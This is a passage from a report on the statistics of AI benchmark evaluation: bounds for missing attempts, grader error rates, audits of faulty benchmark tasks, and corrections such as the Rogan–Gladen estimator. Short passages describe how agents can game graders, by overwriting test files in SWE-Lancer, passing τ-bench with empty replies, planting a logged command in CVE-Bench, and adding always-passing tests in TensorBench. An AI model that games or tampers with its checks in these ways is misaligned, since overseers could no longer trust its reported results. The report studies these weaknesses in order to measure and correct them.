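Evaluators can also combine the bounds from sources that are missing different attempts. Manski gives an example with three doctors who treat similar patients. The bounds on the survival rate are 40% to 70% for the first doctor's patients, 20% to 60% for the second's and 50% to 100% for the third's. If the true survival rate is the same for all three groups, it must be between 50% and 60%, where all three ranges overlap.

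Suppose a second laboratory repeats the invented evaluation, loses a different set of attempts and gets bounds of 12% to 20%. If the system has the same failure rate in both laboratories, that rate must lie within both sets of bounds, which narrows the range to 12% to 15.4%, ignoring sampling error. The assumption of equal rates is doubtful if the laboratories reach the model through different providers, because the choice of provider affected scores in Epoch AI's tests.

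### Finding the tipping point

A tipping-point analysis calculates how often the missing attempts would have to fail to change a conclusion. Suppose a company will deploy the system only if its true failure rate is at most 12%. The system has 94 known failures and can have up to 26 more without exceeding that limit, so it misses the requirement if at least 27 of the 60 missing attempts (45%) would have failed.

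Whether 45% is plausible depends on why the attempts are missing. If the model's provider went offline before they began, there is little reason to expect them to fail four and a half times as often as the others. If the agent ran out of memory during hard tasks, a failure rate of 45% or more among the missing attempts is quite possible.

A loses its lead over B if its missing attempts include at least 28 more failures than B's. If B's 60 missing attempts would have failed as often as its scored ones, about 8 of them would be failures, and A would need 36 failures among its own 60 missing attempts (60%) to tie with B. If both systems' missing attempts would have failed at the same rate, A stays ahead whatever that rate is. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the two systems lost different kinds of attempts.

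In clinical trials, random assignment makes large differences between the groups unlikely. Baker and Freedman, in *A simple method for analyzing data from a randomized trial*, use this to calculate the largest bias to expect if a hidden yes-or-no characteristic makes the missing results differ from the rest. Evaluators can match the two systems more closely by giving them exactly the same tasks, but the attempts missing from one system may still be longer than those missing from the other.

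A tipping point doesn't measure how likely the missing attempts are to reach it. Evaluators who like the published conclusion may be too quick to call the tipping point implausible. They can guard against this by deciding, before they see the results, what range of failure rates they find plausible for the missing attempts.

### What clinical trials do

Clinical trials have similar problems when patients stop treatment or leave the study. Under the intention-to-treat principle, researchers analyse every patient in their assigned group, whether or not they took the treatment. The closest equivalent in an AI evaluation is to fix the planned attempts in advance and keep them all in the denominator.

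Counting missing attempts as failures goes further than intention-to-treat analysis. The International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019) says that under the intention-to-treat principle, researchers should keep following patients who stop treatment and use their actual results. Researchers can still record a heart attack in a patient who has stopped taking a drug, but a crashed AI attempt has no later result to record.

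Intention-to-treat analysis doesn't solve the problem of missing results either. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that it needs almost no assumptions, but only if no results are missing. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) reports that many analyses labelled intention-to-treat stopped following patients after a change in treatment.

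A failure rate based only on scored attempts resembles a simple per-protocol analysis, which includes only patients who followed the treatment plan. Hernán and colleagues explain that this analysis can be biased because these patients may differ from the rest. It measures the effect among patients who followed the plan, but researchers usually want to know what would have happened if everyone had followed it.

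E9(R1) also requires researchers to decide how to treat "intercurrent events", which occur after treatment starts and affect what the results mean or whether they exist at all. Examples include stopping treatment, taking an additional drug and dying. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, applies the idea to AI agents and includes infrastructure failures and running out of steps or tokens. Hernán and colleagues describe the five strategies in E9(R1), which have rough equivalents in AI evaluations:

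| Strategy | In a clinical trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's result even if they stopped treatment | Grade the attempt even if the agent ignored a tool it was given |
| Composite variable | Count death as a bad outcome | Count running out of tokens as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the event had not happened | Estimate the result if the server had not crashed |
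| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would survive under either treatment | Compare systems only on tasks that both would finish |
| While on treatment | Use only results from before the event | Grade the work done before the crash |

Evaluators should choose a strategy for each kind of event before the test begins, because the strategies address different questions. For example, they can count exhausted token budgets as failures while estimating what would have happened without server crashes.

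E9(R1) distinguishes intercurrent events, such as a patient switching drugs, from missing data, such as the results not collected because a patient left the study. A server crash is harder to classify because the answer depends on what evaluators want to measure. If they want to measure the reliability of the whole service, the crash is a failure and no data are missing. If they want to know how the agent would have performed without the crash, they have chosen the hypothetical strategy, and the result they need is missing.

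Hernán and colleagues criticise some of the strategies, objecting that researchers can't identify the patients who would survive under either treatment, because each patient receives only one. They also object that "while on treatment" describes which data to use but not what the researchers want to estimate. Grading only the work done before a crash has the same weakness, because an unfinished repair that fails its tests might have passed an hour later.

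### Rerunning a sample of the missing attempts

Evaluators can often rerun an AI attempt. Clinical researchers can't restart a trial for a patient, but they can put extra effort into finding a random sample of the people whose results are missing. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) uses this approach together with worst-case bounds.

The same method can save money when AI attempts are expensive. Suppose all 60 missing attempts in the invented evaluation ended before the model produced anything. The evaluators rerun 30 of them, chosen at random. Five fail, 23 succeed and two crash again. The failure rate in this sample is 5/30 if the two crashes count as successes and 7/30 if they count as failures. Applying these rates to all 60 missing attempts gives 10 to 14 failures, so the overall failure rate is between 10.4% and 10.8%, with less than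 a percentage point of sampling error on either side.

Rerunning an AI attempt produces a new result, whereas finding a missing patient recovers that patient's original result. The bias described earlier for reruns can therefore remain unless the original attempt ended before the model did anything. Resuming the original attempt from a saved state is better when the software allows it.

A rerun also measures something different if the evaluators change the conditions. Li and colleagues raised the token limit when they reran incomplete responses, and the last 577 reruns produced 515 complete answers. Without those answers, the bounds on the share of correct answers would have been 8.1 percentage points apart instead of 2.1. But the researchers note that the score no longer measures performance under a single token limit.

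### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Worst-case bounds have been criticized as too wide almost since they were first used. In 1953, the statistician William Cochran used them for surveys with missing answers. He later abandoned them because the results were often very conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

The bounds are especially wide in studies of cause and effect. If half the patients take one drug and half take another, the researchers never see how each patient would have done on the other drug. Half of the possible results are missing for each drug, so the bounds on the difference between the drugs are 100 percentage points apart and always include zero. An AI evaluation can run two systems on every task, so the bounds may be only a few points apart.

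Evaluators also have more control over missing results than survey researchers do, because they can fix their infrastructure, rerun attempts or use a more reliable grader. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judge models failed to label 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs, and larger judge models generally left fewer outputs unlabeled than smaller ones. The bounds on any failure rate based on all those outputs would be 9.7 percentage points apart, and a more reliable judge model could narrow them considerably.

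Wide bounds can also be a useful warning that a single failure rate would depend heavily on what the evaluators assumed about the missing attempts. The two Qwen systems that Lin and colleagues tested had coverage of about 54%, so the bounds on each one's failure rate would be about 46 points apart.

The objection is strongest when failures are rare. If a system fails 1% of its scored attempts and 6% of all attempts are missing, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 6.9%. The upper bound assumes that every missing attempt failed, although only 1% of scored attempts did. If the logs show that the missing attempts ended before the model produced anything, a rate close to 1% is much more likely. Evaluators can publish that estimate alongside the bounds and cite the log evidence for it.

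## How graders err and what audits have found

Worst-case bounds account for attempts without a verdict, but not for wrong verdicts. A grader's missed failures lower the measured failure rate, while its false alarms raise it. Evaluators can measure both kinds of error with an audit that compares the grader's verdicts with a more careful check of the same attempts. Many published audits instead count the tasks with faulty tests or answer keys, which is a less direct measure of grader error.

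### Counting the two kinds of mistake

Suppose experts check all 940 scored attempts in the invented evaluation and find 20 false alarms and 6 missed failures:

| | Really failed | Really succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marked as a failure | 74 | 20 (false alarms) | 94 |
| Grader passed | 6 (missed failures) | 840 | 846 |
| Total | 80 | 860 | 940 |

The grader caught 74 of the 80 real failures, so its sensitivity is 92.5%. It passed 840 of the 860 real successes, so its specificity is 97.7%.

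A grader with high specificity can still report many false failures. This one raises a false alarm on only 2.3% of successes, but 20 of the 94 failures it reports (21%) are false. That share depends on how often the system fails as well as on the grader. If the system had really failed 400 attempts, the same grader would have marked about 370 of them correctly and raised about 13 false alarms, so only 3% of its reported failures would be false.

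Audits often report the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six graders of GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Of the programs that each grader accepted and the researchers could classify, 51.7% to 66.9% broke the task's requirements. That share depends partly on how many of the 716 programs were faulty, and the researchers had built some of them as test cases, so it doesn't mean that the graders missed more than half of all failures. Each grader also wrongly rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 correct programs, or 5.2% to 12.2%. This false-alarm rate is easier to apply elsewhere because it is calculated only from correct programs.

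Papers about code usually treat a pass as the positive result, so they confusingly call a false alarm a "false negative" and a missed failure a "false positive".

Many evaluators report only overall agreement, the share of attempts on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict. In the table, they agree on 914 of 940 attempts, or 97.2%. But when failures are rare, agreement can be high even if the grader misses most of them. A grader that passed every attempt would agree with the experts on 860 of the 940 (91.5%). One that caught only 20 of the 80 failures and wrongly failed 10 other attempts would agree on 92.6%.

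A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave its usual share of passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is 0.84 for the grader in the table, 0.33 for the one that misses three quarters of the failures and 0 for the one that passes everything. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses kappa to compare software that writes graders automatically. Kappa is a better summary than plain agreement, but it doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient, so evaluators can't use it to tell whether the published failure rate is too high or too low.

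### Tests that are too strict

A test suite can fail a correct solution by requiring something that the task doesn't. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two ways this happens, one of which is through tests it calls narrow. In one task, an agent has to make a diagram-drawing tool recognise Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. If the agent gives its function another name, the tests crash before checking whether the diagrams are right.

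The second example comes from a mathematics library whose developers fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task describes only one of the problems, but the tests, which OpenAI calls "wide", check all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed because of the other two.

Both faults come from how SWE-bench tasks are built. Developers wrote the tests to check their own changes, and they knew details that the agent doesn't. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a tiny mismatch, in which the task asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

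Most programming problems have more than one correct solution. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and benchmarks in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. In one of the studies, 45 of 177 correct repairs differed in wording from the developers' own. Comparing how two repairs behave is fairer than comparing their text, but it can still penalise a harmless difference, such as how each handles an input the task doesn't mention.

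Tests can also become too strict over time. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its graders look for particular elements on live websites. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks involving the Chrome browser. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

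### Tests that are too weak

A test suite misses failures when it checks too little. KernelBench, a test of GPU programming, runs each program on random numbers, always in the same shape and memory layout, so programs that would fail on other shapes or layouts can pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the share of programs graded correct by about 31 percentage points.

Some graders look for a sign of success that an agent can produce without succeeding. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, one type of attack extracts information by making a database pause. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by including the command where the database would never run it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 points.

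The best-known case is τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. The grader marks the task as a success if the booking database stays the same, which also happens if the agent does nothing. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes all of these tasks, and a failure rate based on these grades would miss each of those failures. That agent scored 38% overall, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

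An agent may also be able to tamper with the grader. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on freelance programming jobs, agents can overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe an early study of automated repair in which a modified version of the PHP programming language helped run the tests of its own repairs. Such weaknesses show how high an agent could score without succeeding at any task, but not how often agents exploit them.

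The same rule can be too strict for one task and too weak for another. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that calls a ready-made addition routine. The call breaks the rules if the task is to write a new addition routine, but it may be allowed if the task is to write a new matrix multiplication routine. A grader that always forbids the call raises false alarms on the matrix task, and one that always permits it misses failures on the addition task.

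### Answer keys, answer extraction and judge models

A wrong answer key usually causes a false alarm, because the grader rejects the correct answer. It can also cause a missed failure if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. An ambiguous question has a similar effect. When Buchanan and colleagues used their audit method on tasks from other benchmarks, reviewers found that a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, had two plausible answers.

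A grader has to find the answer in a response before it can compare that answer with the key. Some graders for MATH, a set of competition problems, look for it after the word "Answer:". If the instructions don't mention this, a model can solve the problem and still be marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which hidden assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

If a grader accepts the right answer anywhere in a response, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. On a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by copying out the whole database.

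Judge models can handle varied wording, but their mistakes may lean in one direction. In the audit by Kashif and colleagues, for example, the two Gemma judges flagged most responses. WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, includes questions whose correct response is that no answer exists. Its judge model accepted an empty reply to these questions as correct.

The order in which a judge model reads two answers may influence its verdict. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by showing each pair in both orders and counting the judge as correct only if its verdict is right both times.

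A second judge model is only a partial check on the first. Buchanan and colleagues asked inexpensive models to decide which of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks were defective. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini agreed on 69 of the 89 (kappa 0.55), and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 79 (kappa 0.77). When two models disagreed about a task, at least one was wrong, but two models can also agree on a wrong answer if they tend to make the same mistakes.

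### What 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified means

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and 500 tasks made the final set. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, of which 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other faults.

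The widely quoted figure of 59.4% is the share of audited tasks that reviewers judged faulty, 82 of 138. The audit did not cover the benchmark's other 362 tasks. If the reviewers were right about the 82, at least 16.4% of all 500 tasks are faulty. The share could be as high as 88.8% if every unaudited task is faulty too.

The true share of tasks with overly strict tests is probably much closer to 16.4%. Models tend to fail tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, so choosing tasks that o3 often failed made such tests far more common in the sample than in the whole benchmark. o3 regularly passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests can't be rejecting every solution.

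The share of faulty tasks also doesn't show how far off a model's score is. If the tests for all 82 faulty tasks had rejected every solution, no model could have scored above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a release of the software had introduced this parameter, and OpenAI concluded that the model had been trained on relevant material. The tests are therefore more likely to reject a correct solution from a model that hasn't memorized the original one, which would bias a comparison with a model that has.

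### Audits of other benchmarks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

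Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports an even higher share for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems written by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the changes raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

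Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, using AI agents, reports from users and records of earlier attempts, and the maintainers decided which repairs to make. They revised 28 tasks. In 16, the instruction and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package, had changed since its release. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.)

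| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed in detail | Found faulty | Share of reviewed tasks | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agent review | 286 of 731 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 of 89 | 28 | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| FrontierMath | 350 of 350 | 147 | 42.0% | 42.0% |

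OpenAI found faults in 16.4% of all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 27.4% to 34.1% of those in the newer SWE-bench Pro. Its headline figures, 59.4% for Verified and about 30% for Pro, make the newer benchmark look much better because the first is a share of the tasks reviewed and the second is a share of the whole benchmark. Comparing shares of the whole benchmark is still rough, because OpenAI chose the tasks for review in different ways.

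Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks for agents. In seven, the grader could misjudge whether an agent had succeeded. The tasks themselves were faulty in seven, so that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. The researchers chose prominent benchmarks that covered a range of skills, so the results don't show how common these faults are in benchmarks generally.

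### How much repairs change the scores

Terminal-Bench provides the best evidence of how faulty tasks affect scores, because Buchanan and colleagues ran the same 19 agents on it before and after faulty tasks were repaired. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders (1 would mean they were identical), although some agents moved by up to three places.

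Five tasks account for about 63% of the total change across the repaired tasks. On each of the five, the average pass rate rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. On polyglot-rust-c, for example, it rose from 5% to 66.7% after the maintainers changed only the tests. Two of the five tasks also received more memory, so better grading may not explain all of their improvement.

Some repairs lowered the pass rate. On overfull-hbox, it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. A fault in the environment had left the grader without the correct result to compare against, and the grader had accepted work that the repaired version rejects. This drop is not visible in the overall score, because the false alarms removed elsewhere outweighed the missed failures.

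The repairs helped some agents more than others. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, gained over 7 points more than the overall trend predicted and climbed three places, whereas the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so repairing them made little difference to agents that rarely solve hard tasks. Stronger agents also lose more points to false alarms, because only correct solutions can be wrongly rejected. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions, an agent that solves 80% of tasks loses 8 points and one that solves 20% loses 2. Faulty tests can therefore make the gap between two agents look too small even when their ranking is correct.

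A stable ranking is reassuring to someone who only wants to choose the best agent, but it does little to show whether an agent fails 20% or 30% of the time.

### Why checking only the failures gives a one-sided result

Evaluators often audit only the attempts that the grader marked as failures. This saves work when failures are few, and a surprising failure is a natural place to look for a mistake. But such an audit can find only false alarms, because any failures the grader missed are among the attempts it passed, which nobody has checked. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. It arises, for example, when doctors give a definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, and so never learn how many sick patients the first test missed.

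In the invented evaluation, experts who check only the 94 reported failures will find the 20 false alarms and reduce the failure rate from 10% to 74/940, or 7.9%. The real rate among scored attempts is 8.5%, because the grader also missed 6 failures. If it had missed 200, the audit would still produce 7.9%, although the real rate would be 29.1%. This kind of audit can lower a failure rate but never raise it. It also can't measure the grader's sensitivity or specificity, since both require counting the mistakes among the passed attempts.

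In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug in a program and writes a hidden test for it, and a second agent tries to repair the program. In 158 attempts, the repaired program passed every other test but failed the hidden one. Two researchers checked a random sample of 50 of these and found 45 real failures, 3 false alarms and 2 ambiguous cases. The false alarm rate was 6%, with a 95% interval of 2.1% to 16.2%. This is good evidence that the hidden tests are seldom too strict, but the audit didn't measure how many bad repairs they accepted, because it covered only repairs that failed them.

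Verification bias may also affect which grader faults developers find while building a benchmark. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 grader faults found while building and auditing one set of tasks. Of these, 24 made graders reject correct work and only 2 made them accept incorrect work. The graders may really have been too strict, but developers are also more likely to investigate when a good solution fails than when a bad one passes.

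OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified selected tasks rather than attempts, with a similar effect. The audit would have skipped any task with tests so weak that almost any repair passes, because o3 would have solved it consistently. The benchmark does contain weak tests. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks without a correct repair. The SWE-bench Pro audit also used tests and instructions to filter tasks, and its engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

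### Ways to find missed failures

The most direct way to find grader errors is to check a random sample of all attempts, including passes. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve did this with 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It ran ten model configurations three times on each task and used a judge model to check whether each solution worked. VentureBeat reports that the SWE-bench Pro tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

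These figures need care because Datacurve had an interest in the result and its reference was a judge model, which makes mistakes of its own. The 24% could also be a share of the correct solutions or of all attempts. The design gives 900 attempts per benchmark. Suppose half of them were correct. If the tests rejected 24% of the correct solutions, they raised 108 false alarms and their specificity was 76%. If false alarms made up 24% of all attempts, there were 216 and the specificity was only 52%. VentureBeat's wording suggests the first reading, but an audit should publish the four counts so that readers don't have to infer which is meant.

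A random sample needs to be large if missed failures are rare. In the invented evaluation, 6 of the 846 passed attempts were really failures, and a random check of 100 passes would miss all of them almost half the time.

Evaluators can instead check every attempt for suspicious signs. In *TensorBench* (2026), agents add features to a software framework, and an attempt passes if the framework's tests succeed afterwards. Because agents can add or change tests, two judge models examined all 1,393 attempts for signs such as an added test that would pass whatever the code did. Of the attempts on which they reached a verdict, the judges flagged at most 1.5% for each of five agents, 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 and 17.0% for Qwen3. The judges weren't asked whether the code worked, so a flagged attempt is not necessarily a missed failure. But the differences suggest that the tests miss more failures for some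 agents than for others. If so, a sensitivity measured on one agent may be wrong for another.

A third method is to give the grader attempts whose quality is already known. Zhang and colleagues tested official graders with a correct solution, an empty one and versions they had damaged on purpose, for instance by deleting a line of a correct repair or the last change an agent made to a database. If the grader accepts a damaged version and a person confirms that it is wrong, the grader has missed a failure. This method needs few resources and tests for both kinds of mistake. But a deleted line may be easier to detect than agents' real mistakes, so the method may overestimate the grader's sensitivity.

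Benchmark auditors also have to check the tasks in which they found no faults. When Buchanan and colleagues applied their method to 34 random tasks from a new collection called Harbor-Index, it flagged 14, and human reviewers confirmed that 12 of those were faulty. The reviewers also examined the 20 unflagged tasks and found faults that the method had missed, including a wrong answer in a key and a grader that could give different verdicts on the same work. For Terminal-Bench, the researchers report that their method found 71.4% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired. That figure is less informative because it leaves out faults that nobody noticed, and because the method helped choose the repairs.

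### When experts disagree about the right verdict

Sensitivity and specificity compare a grader's verdicts with the correct ones, which in practice usually come from somebody's judgement. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) tested how stable such judgements are. Language models had examined code that passed its tests and picked out solutions they considered wrong. Two of the researchers then reviewed 15 of these solutions without seeing the models' verdicts. One judged 10 to be wrong, and the other 12. Depending on whose labels serve as the reference, the tests had missed real failures in 67% or 80% of the 15 solutions.

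Experts can disagree even in mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how mathematicians spent two days grading proofs written by AI models. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, as mathematics journals do. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

A single group of reviewers may also change its mind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed a basic set of tests but failed a more extensive one. The researchers wanted to know how many were wrong and how many had failed for another reason, such as a faulty extra test or an input that the task didn't allow. As they revised their written rules, the share they considered wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. About 600 programs were no longer considered wrong, though their code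 hadn't changed. The researchers published all three figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rules.

Errors in an audit's reference labels can make a grader look better or worse than it is. Suppose a grader judges all 940 attempts correctly, and an expert catches all 80 failures but mistakenly marks 17 of the 860 successes as failures. Measured against the expert's labels, the grader has missed 17 of 97 failures, so its sensitivity appears to be 82% instead of 100%. If a persuasive but wrong answer fools both the expert and a judge model, the audit counts a missed failure as a correct pass. The risk is greater if the expert has seen the grader's explanation. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers formed their own opinions before they could read the automated analysis, which reduces this risk but doesn't rule out some influence on their final labels.

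More experts can correct careless mistakes, but they can't settle what an ambiguous task requires. Someone has to decide, and different decisions lead to different benchmarks. When an instruction and its tests disagreed in Terminal-Bench, the AI developer Z.ai changed the instruction to state what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any solution that fits the instruction. They argue that Z.ai's method gives away part of the solution and makes the task easier. An attempt that failed the old tests could count as a grading error under their repair and a real failure under Z.ai's.

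Evaluators should therefore treat human labels as a second measurement that can also be wrong. At least two reviewers should label the same attempts independently and without seeing the grader's verdict, so that evaluators can calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity against each reviewer. Wu and colleagues also recommend keeping uncertain cases in a separate category. Evaluators can then calculate the result with those cases counted each way, as they would for missing attempts. In the sample from *SWE-Duel*, false alarms make up 6% of the reported failures if the two ambiguous cases were real failures and 10% if they were not.

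## Correcting a failure rate for measured grader error

If evaluators know how often a grader misses failures and how often it raises false alarms, they can work out the true failure rate from its verdicts. They rarely know either figure exactly, because having experts check all 940 scored attempts would make the grader unnecessary. Instead, experts label a smaller calibration set, which the evaluators use to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

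### From the true rate to the apparent rate and back

A grader reports a failure either because it caught a real one or because it raised a false alarm. The apparent failure rate is the sum of the two:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

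Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Suppose experts label 400 attempts for the invented evaluation. The grader catches 85 of the 100 real failures and wrongly marks 9 of the 300 real successes as failures, so its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 97%. It would mark 3% of attempts as failures if every attempt succeeded, and 85% if every attempt failed. The published 10% is 7 points above the 3% minimum in this 82-point range, so the corrected failure rate is 7/82, or 8.5%.

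A rate of 8.5% means about 80 real failures among the 940 scored attempts. The grader would catch about 68 of them and wrongly fail about 26 of the other 860, which gives the 94 reported failures. The correction applies only to scored attempts, so the 60 missing ones still need bounds.

### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each has its own sampling error. Statisticians combine them with the delta method, which works out how much a small error in each input changes the result. With A for the apparent rate, T for the corrected rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

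[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/s + T² × Se(1 − Se)/f] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of scored attempts, and s and f are the numbers of real successes and real failures in the calibration set. In the example, the standard error is 1.66 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 5.3% to 11.8%. Ignoring grader error gave a narrower interval of 8.1% to 11.9%, centred on the wrong rate.

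Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 44% of this variance and uncertainty about the sensitivity for only 5%. Most attempts succeed, so even a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. If the specificity were 95% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would be 6.3%, and if it were 99%, the corrected rate would be 10.7%. Raising the sensitivity by 10 points would lower the corrected rate only to 7.6%, and lowering it by 10 points would raise the rate only to 9.7%. The calibration set has nine false alarms among 300 successes, which is compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 94.4% to 98.4%.

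*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen estimator to judge models. The paper treats "correct" as the positive result, so its sensitivity is this report's specificity, and vice versa.

They recommend an adjusted interval for small samples. Evaluators add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind each of the two accuracy figures, add about two failures and two passes to the main results, and then apply the delta method with a slight shift of the centre. In the invented evaluation, the adjusted interval is 5.1% to 11.8%, almost the same as before. The adjustment matters more if the grader makes no mistakes on, say, 20 labelled successes, because the unadjusted formula would then treat its specificity as exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

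### When raw verdicts overstate or understate failures

The apparent rate is correct only when false alarms and missed failures are equal in number. For the grader in the example, this happens at a true failure rate of 3/(3 + 15), or 16.7%. The apparent rate is too high below that point, where successes are common enough that false alarms outnumber missed failures, and too low above it.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. These errors cancel out when the true failure rate is 25%. A system that really fails 5% of the time would appear to fail 13% of the time, while one that really fails 60% of the time would appear to fail 46% of the time. The judge's errors therefore shrink the gap between the two systems from 55 points to 33.

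They simulated this judge with 1,000 graded answers and 200 expert labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini judging which of two answers voters had preferred. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied, and its intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

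### Choosing which attempts to label

Evaluators can narrow the interval without paying for more labels by choosing a better mix of failures and successes. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for graders that are fairly accurate. In the terms used here, it is:

failures to label ÷ successes to label ≈ A/(1 − A) × √((1 − Se)/(1 − Sp))

For the invented evaluation, the ratio is about 1 to 4, so 400 labels should cover about 80 failures and 320 successes. The calibration set of 100 failures and 300 successes is close to this. An even split would widen the interval from 6.5 to 7.1 percentage points. Evaluators don't know the sensitivity and specificity in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled attempts of each kind and using the results to divide the remaining labels.

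Finding enough failures is difficult, because a random sample of 400 scored attempts would contain only about 34. If evaluators look for failures only among the attempts that the grader flagged, verification bias will make the grader's sensitivity appear to be 100%. Selecting attempts on which a model was unsure can also mislead. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this can underrepresent the errors that the model made confidently.

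### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, corrects the failure rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents PPI as an alternative to building a better judge model. Evaluators accept that the judge is biased, measure the bias on a small set of human labels and subtract it.

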